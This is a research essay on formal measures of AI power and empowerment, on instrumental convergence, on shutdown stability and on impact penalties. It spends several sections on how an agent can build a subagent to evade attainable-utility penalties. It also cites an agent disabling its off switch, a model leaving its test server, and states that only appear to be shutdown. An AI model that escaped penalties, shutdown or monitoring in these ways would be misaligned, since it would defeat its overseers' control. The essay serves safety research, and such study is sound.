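$I$ is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Communication engineers call the maximum of $I$ the *channel capacity*, the most information that a noisy line can carry. In empowerment, the environment is the line, the agent's actions are the signal sent, and the later state is the signal received. The probabilities are used only to calculate how much influence the agent could have, so the agent need not choose its actions at random.

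When each action has only one possible result, $H(S \mid A)$ is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. At the dead end that is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and at the hub it is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. At the start, empowerment depends on the horizon $n$. After one step the agent can be in two places, which gives 1 bit, and after two steps it can be in four, which gives 2 bits. Turner and colleagues criticise the choice of $n$ as arbitrary, and in one of their examples the value alternates between even and odd horizons and never converges.

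Unreliable actions reduce empowerment much more than they reduce POWER. If one move in ten from the hub ends at one of the other two final states instead of the intended one, empowerment falls by more than a third, from 1.58 bits to 1.02. POWER falls only from 0.75 to about 0.71, because the state the agent reaches by mistake still gives an average reward of 3/8.

### Adding a subagent

Suppose the agent at the hub can start a subagent, and both move at the same time, each to one of the three final states. The agent tries to maximize the total reward from the states they occupy, counting each state once. On average, the best of three uniform rewards is 3/4 and the second best is 1/2. If the agent takes the best state and sends its subagent to the second best, the expected total is 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4.

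Reachability changes in a different way. The agent could already reach each final state, but the subagent lets it collect from a combination of states, such as the first and third together. Collecting from all three remains impossible.

The agent and the subagent can each end in any of three states, so there are nine joint outcomes and empowerment is $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, exactly double what it was without the subagent. But some of the differences between these outcomes don't affect the total, such as which of the two is in which state. There are only six different sets of occupied states, which gives 2.58 bits. If the agent and the subagent always go to different states, three sets remain, and empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as without a subagent, even though the expected total is two thirds higher.

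Empowerment depends on which features of the future one counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the later state. A sensor that covered only the agent's own position would leave out the subagent.

The gain in POWER depends just as much on the goals. The 5/4 figure holds for goals that add rewards together. If three repairs all fix the same fault and only the best one counts, a subagent adds nothing and POWER stays at 3/4. If each of the nine joint outcomes has its own independent reward, POWER rises to 9/10.

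### Control of the subagent

The calculations so far assume that the subagent does exactly what the agent wants. The table below does not make that assumption, but it still uses the total reward and all nine joint outcomes.

| Subagent at the hub | Expected total reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Follows every instruction | 1.25 | 3.17 |
| Shares the agent's goal but takes no instructions | 1.25 | 1.58 |
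| Picks a final state at random | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Always goes to a wrong state, in a fixed pattern that the agent doesn't know | 0.88 | 3.17 |

A subagent that shares the agent's goal can go to the second-best state on its own. The agent gets the full benefit, though its actions have no effect on where the subagent goes. A random subagent adds less, 1/4 on average, because it only sometimes finds a state the agent has left free. The agent gains no empowerment in either case. An operator who tracked only an agent's control over its subagents would miss the benefit it gets from subagents that share its goal.

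In the last row, the subagent goes to the second state when asked for the first, to the third when asked for the second, and to the first when asked for the third. The agent's instructions fully determine where the subagent goes, so empowerment is as high as with perfect obedience. But an agent that doesn't know the pattern sends its subagent to the wrong state every time. If the agent learned the pattern, it could ask for a different state and get 1.25 again.

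The standard definition of POWER would give 1.25 for this row even if the agent knew nothing, because it uses the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. They therefore propose a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. In their example, an agent can end in any of five final states. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. The second version seems better for delegation, since an orchestrator may not know its subagents' strengths.

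Other agents can also lower an agent's empowerment. In Shah and colleagues' model, each agent tries to control its own future state, and the other agents' actions interfere with its capacity to do so. When they simulated two mechanically linked agents that each maximised their own empowerment, one came to dominate if their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. A subagent can therefore raise an agent's empowerment if it responds to the agent's instructions, or lower it if it acts independently on the same things.

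### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

POWER with independent uniform rewards levels off as the number of options grows, while empowerment keeps rising. An agent that can choose among 100 final states has a POWER of 0.990 and an empowerment of 6.6 bits. With 200 final states, its POWER is 0.995 and its empowerment is 7.6 bits. If the hub's three final states always had the same reward, the hub's POWER would be 1/2, the same as the dead end's, but its empowerment would still be 1.58 bits.

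*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how much empowerment can differ from a person's average chance of attaining each of several goals, a measure similar in spirit to POWER. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An AI assistant can make seven switches respond to the person, but none of the switches matters to any goal. The person then has eight choices at every step, including doing nothing, which gives 3 × $\log_2 8$ = 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant instead lets the person attain whichever goal they have, empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches.

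They also prove that, as long as no outcome satisfies two goals at once, a person who can reliably attain many goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. But they also show that no amount of empowerment guarantees that the person can attain even one of the goals.

To see how often this matters in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal attainment averaged 0.58, so the two measures put roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. These environments favoured agreement because every outcome could be somebody's goal and there were no useless switches. Agreement is probably lower in real software, where most of what an agent can change is irrelevant to its task.

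### Estimates for language-model agents

For a real agent nobody can list all the states, and the same state may appear in many different words. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that works from transcripts. It estimates *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

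Here $a_t$ is the agent's next action and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. This formula averages over what the agent does under its policy $\pi$, so an option the agent never uses doesn't count, whereas Klyubin's formula takes a maximum over everything the agent could do.

EELMA trains two neural networks to pick out the true later observation from among observations from other runs. One network receives only the agent's current observation, and the other also receives the action. If the action makes the later observation easier to recognise, it had an influence, and the difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much. Song and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When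 the researchers randomly reworded the grid descriptions, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on average and EELMA by 0.05.

In these puzzles, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward. Without written reasoning, an agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites, the researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. In three of four domains, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but these figures are fragile because they come from only four models. In the fourth, shopping, there was no clear relationship. Over all the results together, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simple counts of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

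The exceptions resemble the useless switches. Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks, although it did badly at them, because it left the test server and browsed real websites in 40% of its runs. In the retail domain of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, small models had higher empowerment than large ones because they invented invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages. A monitor based on this measure would have flagged both cases, and a safety team would need more than the score to see that only the first deserves attention.

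Song and colleagues also tested whether the method detects when an agent gains access. They changed one website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before doing its task. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. True values can't be negative, so the estimates contain some error, but the difference was statistically significant. The difference came mainly from the password, since it was not significant for usernames alone. This is a promising result for monitoring, because nobody had specified that logging in was important. However, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the test covered only one kind of access on one site.

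Other researchers have used empowering humans as a training goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to judge how predictable each stretch of existing code was, and trained the assistant on the longest stretch that stayed below a threshold of surprise. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With simulated programmers, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary examples. These results show that the assistant was useful, but they are weaker evidence that it empowered programmers, because the researchers used predictability as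 a stand-in for empowerment and never measured how much control the programmers had.

POWER is harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the agent would do at goals nobody has given it. One could restart an agent from the same point with many different goals and average its results, but this would need at least one full run per goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a less demanding check for the people who use a system, which compares how often they get what they want with how often they would get it by chance. If there are three equally likely goals that never overlap, the chance rate is one in three, and a 90% success rate guarantees that outcomes contain at least 1.02 bits of information about what people wanted. They have not yet applied the check to the logs of a deployed system.

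Tests of power-seeking in current models mostly use less formal measures. *SysAdmin* (2026) uses language models as judges. They read an agent's instructions, commands and reasoning, then score the agent on self-preservation, autonomy, acquiring resources, changing its environment and concealment. Unlike the four formulas, judges can consider whether an operator asked for an action. But they tended to be too strict, and often flagged actions that were merely excessive as power-seeking.

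Neither approach yet gives a good estimate for an agent that delegates. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out indirect influence over what other agents believe, decide and do, which is most of the influence an orchestrator has. If a subagent works for an hour and returns a three-line report, the orchestrator's transcript will show almost none of that work. An estimate would probably have to include the subagents' transcripts, which requires knowing that those subagents exist.

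## Why most goals favour keeping options open, and where the argument stops

Measuring an agent's options does not show whether the agent will try to keep them. Many writers on AI risk expect it to try whatever its goal, because options are useful for nearly everything. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for idealised agents, but philosophers disagree about how much this result predicts about real ones.

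### From basic drives to instrumental convergence

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "basic drives". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom kept the idea but objected to the word "drive", which we wouldn't normally use for something people do because it serves their other goals, such as filing a tax return.

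Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, people can't count on a very intelligent agent to have acceptable goals, but they can still guess at some of the means it would use.

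Bostrom points out that a software agent that can duplicate itself need not care whether a particular copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goal does. A successor or a subagent could then serve the purpose of self-preservation, and keeping the goal unchanged would matter more than keeping the program running. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, while Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that it does favour doing so.

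### Swapping rewards

Turner and colleagues made Bostrom's "wide range" of goals more precise by counting. Take the earlier example, in which an agent chooses between a dead end and a hub that leads to three final states. Suppose the rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the dead end and the three final states. In six of these, the dead end gets 0.9 and a patient agent goes there. In the other 18, one of the final states gets 0.9 and the agent goes to the hub, so the hub is optimal for three-quarters of the goals.

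Swapping rewards gives the same answer without a list. In any assignment where the dead end has the highest reward, exchanging that reward with the one at any of the three final states makes the agent prefer the hub. No two swaps produce the same new assignment, so every goal that favours the dead end comes with three that favour the hub. The argument doesn't require uniform rewards, and it also holds for an agent that cares about one place and is indifferent to the rest.

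Patience matters because going through the hub takes a step without reward. The agent prefers the hub only if the best final reward, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, is higher than the reward at the dead end. If rewards are independent and uniform, the probability of this is $\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the hub is optimal for about 68% of goals, and at 0.5 for only 38%. When the discount factor is below two thirds, the dead end is optimal for most goals.

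### The conditions of the theorems

To make the argument general, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how much time it spends in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right], \qquad V^{\pi}_r(s,\gamma) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\cdot \mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$, and $\mathbf{r}$ lists the reward of every state. An agent's options are all the lists $\mathbf{f}$ it can produce. A larger set of options contains a *copy* of a smaller one if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. An option is useful if it is the single best one for at least one goal.

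| What tends to be true | What the environment must be like | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| One state has at least as much POWER as another | Its options contain a copy of the other state's useful options | Any |
| One action is optimal at least as often as another | The options after it contain a copy of the options after the other, and no third action leads to states in either branch | Any |
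| An agent ends up in one set of long-run outcomes at least as often as in another | The set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares a state with any remaining useful long-run outcome | The limit as it approaches 1 |

Here, "tends" means that for any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also has a useful option with no counterpart in the smaller, then strictly more rearrangements favour the larger set for at least one reward function or distribution. All three results assume a finite number of states and actions, and an optimal agent that can see the whole state.

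The hub example meets only the last set of conditions. An agent can start collecting reward at the dead end one step earlier than at any final state it reaches through the hub, so renaming states cannot turn the path to the dead end into a path through the hub. This difference in timing doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.

The same result applies to shutdown. An agent that maximises average reward tends not to end up in any single state it can never leave, provided there are other places where it could stay for ever. A robot may still pass through a resting place on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave once it is shut down, so for most goals it avoids being switched off.

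An optimal agent does not always choose the path with more POWER. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, a road leads to three final states and a shortcut leads to two of the same three. The road has a POWER of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3. But a patient agent takes the road only when the state that the shortcut misses is the best one, which happens for one goal in three. For the other goals, the shortcut reaches the best state sooner.

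### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system of any complexity follows an optimal policy, and real agents rarely see the whole state. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and returns the probability $p(X \mid \theta)$ that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever a setting favours $A$, at least $n$ rearrangements of it favour $B$, and all these rearrangements are allowed and different from one another. Among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any setting, it then follows that

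$$\left|\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n \left|\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}\right|$$

In the hub example, $n$ is 3. This result also gives the size of the tendency, whereas the earlier theorems guaranteed only that the hub would do at least as well as the dead end. It covers agents that maximise, agents that choose outcomes at random, and simple learners that try actions and settle on the one that seemed best, but not an agent that always does the same thing whatever its setting.

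The result depends heavily on what the setting changes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, retargeting produces a tendency to survive only if it changes which outcomes the agent values, rather than which moves. The player has five possible opening moves. If all of them except climbing down a ladder are fatal, an agent that chooses by a reward attached to each move will usually pick one of the other four and die. An agent that chooses by what the screen will show a thousand steps later will usually climb down, because it can reach far more screens if it stays alive.

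Turner and Tadepalli expect this kind of retargeting to become easier as training improves. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never leaves the first room of the game, whatever the reward. A method that explores more rooms can learn to stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which is worth more. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, current systems could look harmless partly because they are too limited to be redirected towards outcomes that require power. They present this as speculation, and the evidence comes from a game.

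Turner also came to doubt that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, cited in a footnote to the paper, argues that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. A dog trained to sit with biscuits, for example, may still sit when there is no biscuit in sight. The theorem still applies if different rewards lead to different behaviour, but it then counts training setups, and the link from those to an agent's goals remains an assumption.

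### What a count of goals can predict

Even a correct count may be little guide to the goals that training produces. David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example with the same arithmetic as the hub. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three quarters of the ways to reassign these values among the four acts, a crime gets the highest value. This does not mean Thorstad was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because upbringing and moral learning do not produce values at random.

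Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They say that some rearrangements are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may still find it hard. The dispute is then about how reliably training rules out the bad rearrangements, which no theorem about environments can settle. In one discouraging experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

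Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer in language models, which are trained on a much wider range of material. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model can answer a question correctly and still act differently many steps into a task.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses counting more modestly. Tarsney treats goals as random to describe the position of somebody who knows nothing about them, and does not claim that real agents' goals are anywhere near random. But Tarsney points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. On this view, the count is a reason to check an agent's goals before deploying it.

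Thorstad also shows how easily the count changes if one replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the dead end led to nine such states, a patient agent would choose it over the hub for nine goals in twelve. Perhaps designers could make shutdown attractive by adding states to it, which would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or perhaps a sensible agent would treat all the added states alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

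The best reply is probably that most goals concern the world outside the machine and would give all nine rooms the same reward. The hub would then again be the optimal choice for three goals in four. But this reply assumes something about what agents want, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need no such assumption.

### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people don't try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument also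 needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

To see what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them brings the agent money or computing power. With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to favour those that leave less to chance. For example, one act might have a guaranteed result, while two others each lead to one of four different results with equal odds. If the value of each result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the act with the guaranteed result is the best about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%. This bias can work against self-preservation, because a future that contains a highly disruptive agent may be harder to predict than one without it.

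When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, which agrees with the hub example. Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival, resources or power, although the two biases may favour the same act in a particular decision.

Tarsney defends part of Bostrom's thesis. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the possibilities in every direction, giving the agent a better chance at whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it. Survival and free information often fit one of these descriptions, and more money or computing power may come close.

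Most real choices remove some options while adding others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with any of nine outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

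If an agent could gain nearly complete control over outcomes, almost any goal would favour doing so. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more informative about an agent that could dominate its surroundings than about one among many rivals. The thesis may also be informative about small choices that require an agent to sacrifice almost nothing. For example, if somebody else pays for the tokens, an agent gives up very little by starting another subagent in case it needs one.

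### Options and power over people

Turner and colleagues conjecture from their result about shutdown that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad objects that an agent could use a better position to benefit humanity or save the whales, if that were its goal. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI agents with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, sometimes because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

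Tarsney shows that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and stop deferring. Operators and agents can be in either situation. A subagent that searches a library doesn't reduce its operator's options, but an agent that makes itself impossible to stop does, even if it doesn't want to rule anyone.

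### Goals that favour closing options

For some goals, an agent does best by finishing the task and giving up its options. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery, so both would be irrational. An agent that also wanted its result to last would have more reason to keep its options open.

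A short horizon has a similar effect, as the hub example showed for discount factors below two thirds. A designer can also make stopping attractive by penalising every step the agent takes but not shutdown. The agent then does best to shut down at once. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

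More options can also be a burden, because they take time to compare and having more than other people may provoke resentment. Having fewer options can make an agent more trustworthy. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make deals with it.

An agent can sometimes do better by avoiding information that would change its later choices. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces people who can predict its behaviour without error. They have already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. If the agent learns what they predicted, it will gain nothing by handing one back and will refuse, so it should expect that they predicted a refusal and gave it nothing. It can instead give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.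 It will then hand one back, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, and finish with nine. An agent that could commit to handing one back would finish with 99, so avoiding information can substitute for commitment but leaves the agent 90 paperclips worse off.

### Whether willingness to shut down survives a change of setting

Developers test an agent in one setting and deploy it in another. Even if its goal favours shutting down in the tests, a small difference between the two settings might reverse that. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent can never leave, and ask how large the difference must be before the agent no longer favours shutting down.

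They treat two states as similar if every action brings similar rewards and leads to similar states:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \left\{ c_R\,|R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(s_1,a), P(s_2,a)\big) \right\}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $W_d$ measures how far probability must be moved to turn $P(s_1,a)$ into $P(s_2,a)$. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ set how much the present counts relative to the future. Two settings are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

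Suppose in the original setting every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal shuts down after at most $N$ steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently close setting, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal shuts down after at most $N+1$ steps on average. This holds only if no state outside the safe ones closely resembles them.

Without that requirement, the guarantee fails completely. A state could work just like shutdown, except that an agent in it can choose an action with a one in a thousand chance of escape at each step. The agent would only appear to be shut down, and in about 90% of 100-step tests it would not escape before the test ended. Gunter and colleagues show that adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change, after which nearly optimal agents never shut down.

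A different approach for language models needs neither a reward function nor near-optimal behaviour. It represents each input by its embedding, the list of numbers that a model uses to encode a text. A fixed model responds to slightly different embeddings with slightly different probabilities, which limits how fast its probability of shutting down can fall as its inputs move away from those tested. The approach suits a developer who can keep deployment inputs close to the test inputs, but it gives little assurance about an agent that meets unfamiliar files and websites over a long task.

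The guarantees may also cover only very small changes, and they allow an agent to resist for a while or do harm before it stops. Almost any system can meet the definition trivially. For example, a system with a one in a million chance of shutting down at each step will shut down within a million steps on average, which gives little assurance of safety. Gunter and colleagues mention that one could count an agent as safe only if it shuts down without having created any remote subagents, but say this may be hard to measure in practice.

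## How subagents defeat limits on an agent's power

If most goals favour gaining options, a designer could try to penalise an agent for gaining them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could do at other goals. In small test worlds, this makes agents more careful. But in 2020 Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent able to build a subagent can sometimes avoid the whole penalty, while the subagent gains the power the penalty was meant to prevent.

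### How the penalty works

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward. Correcting it later doesn't help if the agent has already broken something it can't replace. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has specified it yet. Being able to achieve one goal often goes with being able to achieve others, so the paper measures how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which can be random.

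Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the attainable utility for goal $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R_i$ as well as it can. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty $P$, the scale $C$ and the agent's new reward are

$$P(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{C(s)}, \qquad C(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

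Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that raises the first to 5 and lowers the second to 3 has a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4. Dividing by the scale of 10 gives 0.4. The designer sets how strict the penalty is by choosing $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0.67, as in most of the experiments, the penalty subtracts about 0.27 from the agent's reward.

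Penalising an agent for becoming better at achieving goals helps deter it from avoiding shutdown. If the agent predicts that doing nothing will lead to its being switched off, hiding from its operators would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for hiding.

In the experiments, agents moved around small grids where they could jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable an off switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals made the agents behave carefully, though none of the goals was about crates or people. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), reports that the method also works in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, without making the agent worse at its task.

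### What to compare an action with

An impact penalty compares what actually happens with a baseline, which is an imagined course of events. Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. Suppose a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and penalized for any difference from this baseline. Without the robot, the vase would have been destroyed, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

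To avoid this, Turner and colleagues use the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized once for the rescue, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. The formula above uses this baseline.

But comparing a single step can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately hardly changes its attainable utility. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, compared with 250 if the alternative were shutdown. In the experiments, the version of AUP that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this with *rollouts*, in which the agent predicts what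 would happen if it acted and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout.

### Armstrong's gridworld

In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of online posts, Armstrong examined what happens to such penalties when an agent can build another agent. The clearest example is in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The agent is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red button. It gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal works the same way for the red button. The agent can assemble a second robot from three pieces next to it.

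If the agent is $d(s)$ steps from the red button and there is no other robot, its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is

$$V^A_R(s) = \gamma^{d(s)}$$

The superscript $A$ means this is what the original agent could achieve if it did its best to reach the red button. It starts eight steps away, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

Under the inaction baseline this number never changes, because an agent that had done nothing would still be at its starting point. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains alone:

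$$D(s_t) = \max\left(0,\; V^A_R(s_t) - \gamma^8\right)$$

The agent maximises its reward from the blue button minus $\omega D$, where the weight $\omega$ sets how much the penalty counts. The short route to the blue button takes nine steps and passes beside the red button. At that point the agent's attainable utility is 0.90, so the penalty is 0.47. The penalties over the seven steps to that point total about 1.7, which, with a weight of 1, is more than the maximum reward from the blue button.

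A winding corridor also leads to the goal and stays at least eight steps from the red button. It takes 28 steps, which reduces the value of the reward to 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. The penalty works as the designer intended, because the agent still reaches its goal but takes this long detour to avoid gaining a power it doesn't need.

Now suppose the agent spends ten turns building the second robot, its subagent, which walks to the blue button by the short route. The reward arrives after 19 turns and is worth 0.14, nearly three times as much as with the detour. When the robot passes beside the red button, it could step onto the button in one move. But the penalty measures what the original agent could do, and that agent is still eight steps from the red button. Its attainable utility is still 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

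This works only if the agent can't command the subagent. If the agent could tell the subagent to go south at the right moment and the subagent would obey, the red button would be one move away for the agent too. The agent's attainable utility would then be 0.90, and the penalty would again be 0.47.

An agent can take the winding corridor to the blue button without a penalty only because a one-way door stops it from taking the short way back to the red one. Without the door, it would be penalized at the end even if it took the long detour. An agent that stayed at home and built a subagent would still avoid the penalty. Building a subagent would then be the least penalized way to press the blue button, so the penalty would give the agent a reason to delegate.

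The subagent is still partly constrained. If the red button lay in the middle of the short route, the subagent would have to step on it. The agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. Using a subagent therefore turns a rule against being able to press the red button into a rule against pressing it. The new rule is much weaker because an agent can collect a great deal of power without using it on any of the auxiliary goals.

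Armstrong's *Appendix* to the series gives an example where the subagent does become powerful. Any robot that reaches one of the special squares on its grid permanently gains the ability to teleport. The penalty keeps the agent two moves from the nearest special square, so it zigzags along a corridor. If it builds a subagent instead, the subagent goes straight to a special square and then teleports to the goal.

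### Building the subagent without a penalty

The agent must also avoid a penalty while building the subagent, since having a helper would normally make the auxiliary goal easier to achieve. Armstrong's solution is for the agent to write the subagent's program before making it able to move. Under this program, the subagent does nothing until it sees that the agent is not pursuing the auxiliary goal, and then acts freely within whatever restrictions still apply. Attainable utility is calculated by imagining that the agent does pursue that goal, in which case the subagent would stay still and make no difference. Since the agent never actually pursues the goal, the subagent starts acting.

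The stepwise baseline is even easier to escape. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under it, so once the subagent exists, the agent can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing, whatever the subagent does. The agent only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent, and it can do this with a very simple program that tells the subagent to wait for two turns and then do anything at all. During those two turns, the agent could reach a nearby red button at least as fast as the subagent could, so switching the subagent on does not change the agent's attainable utility.

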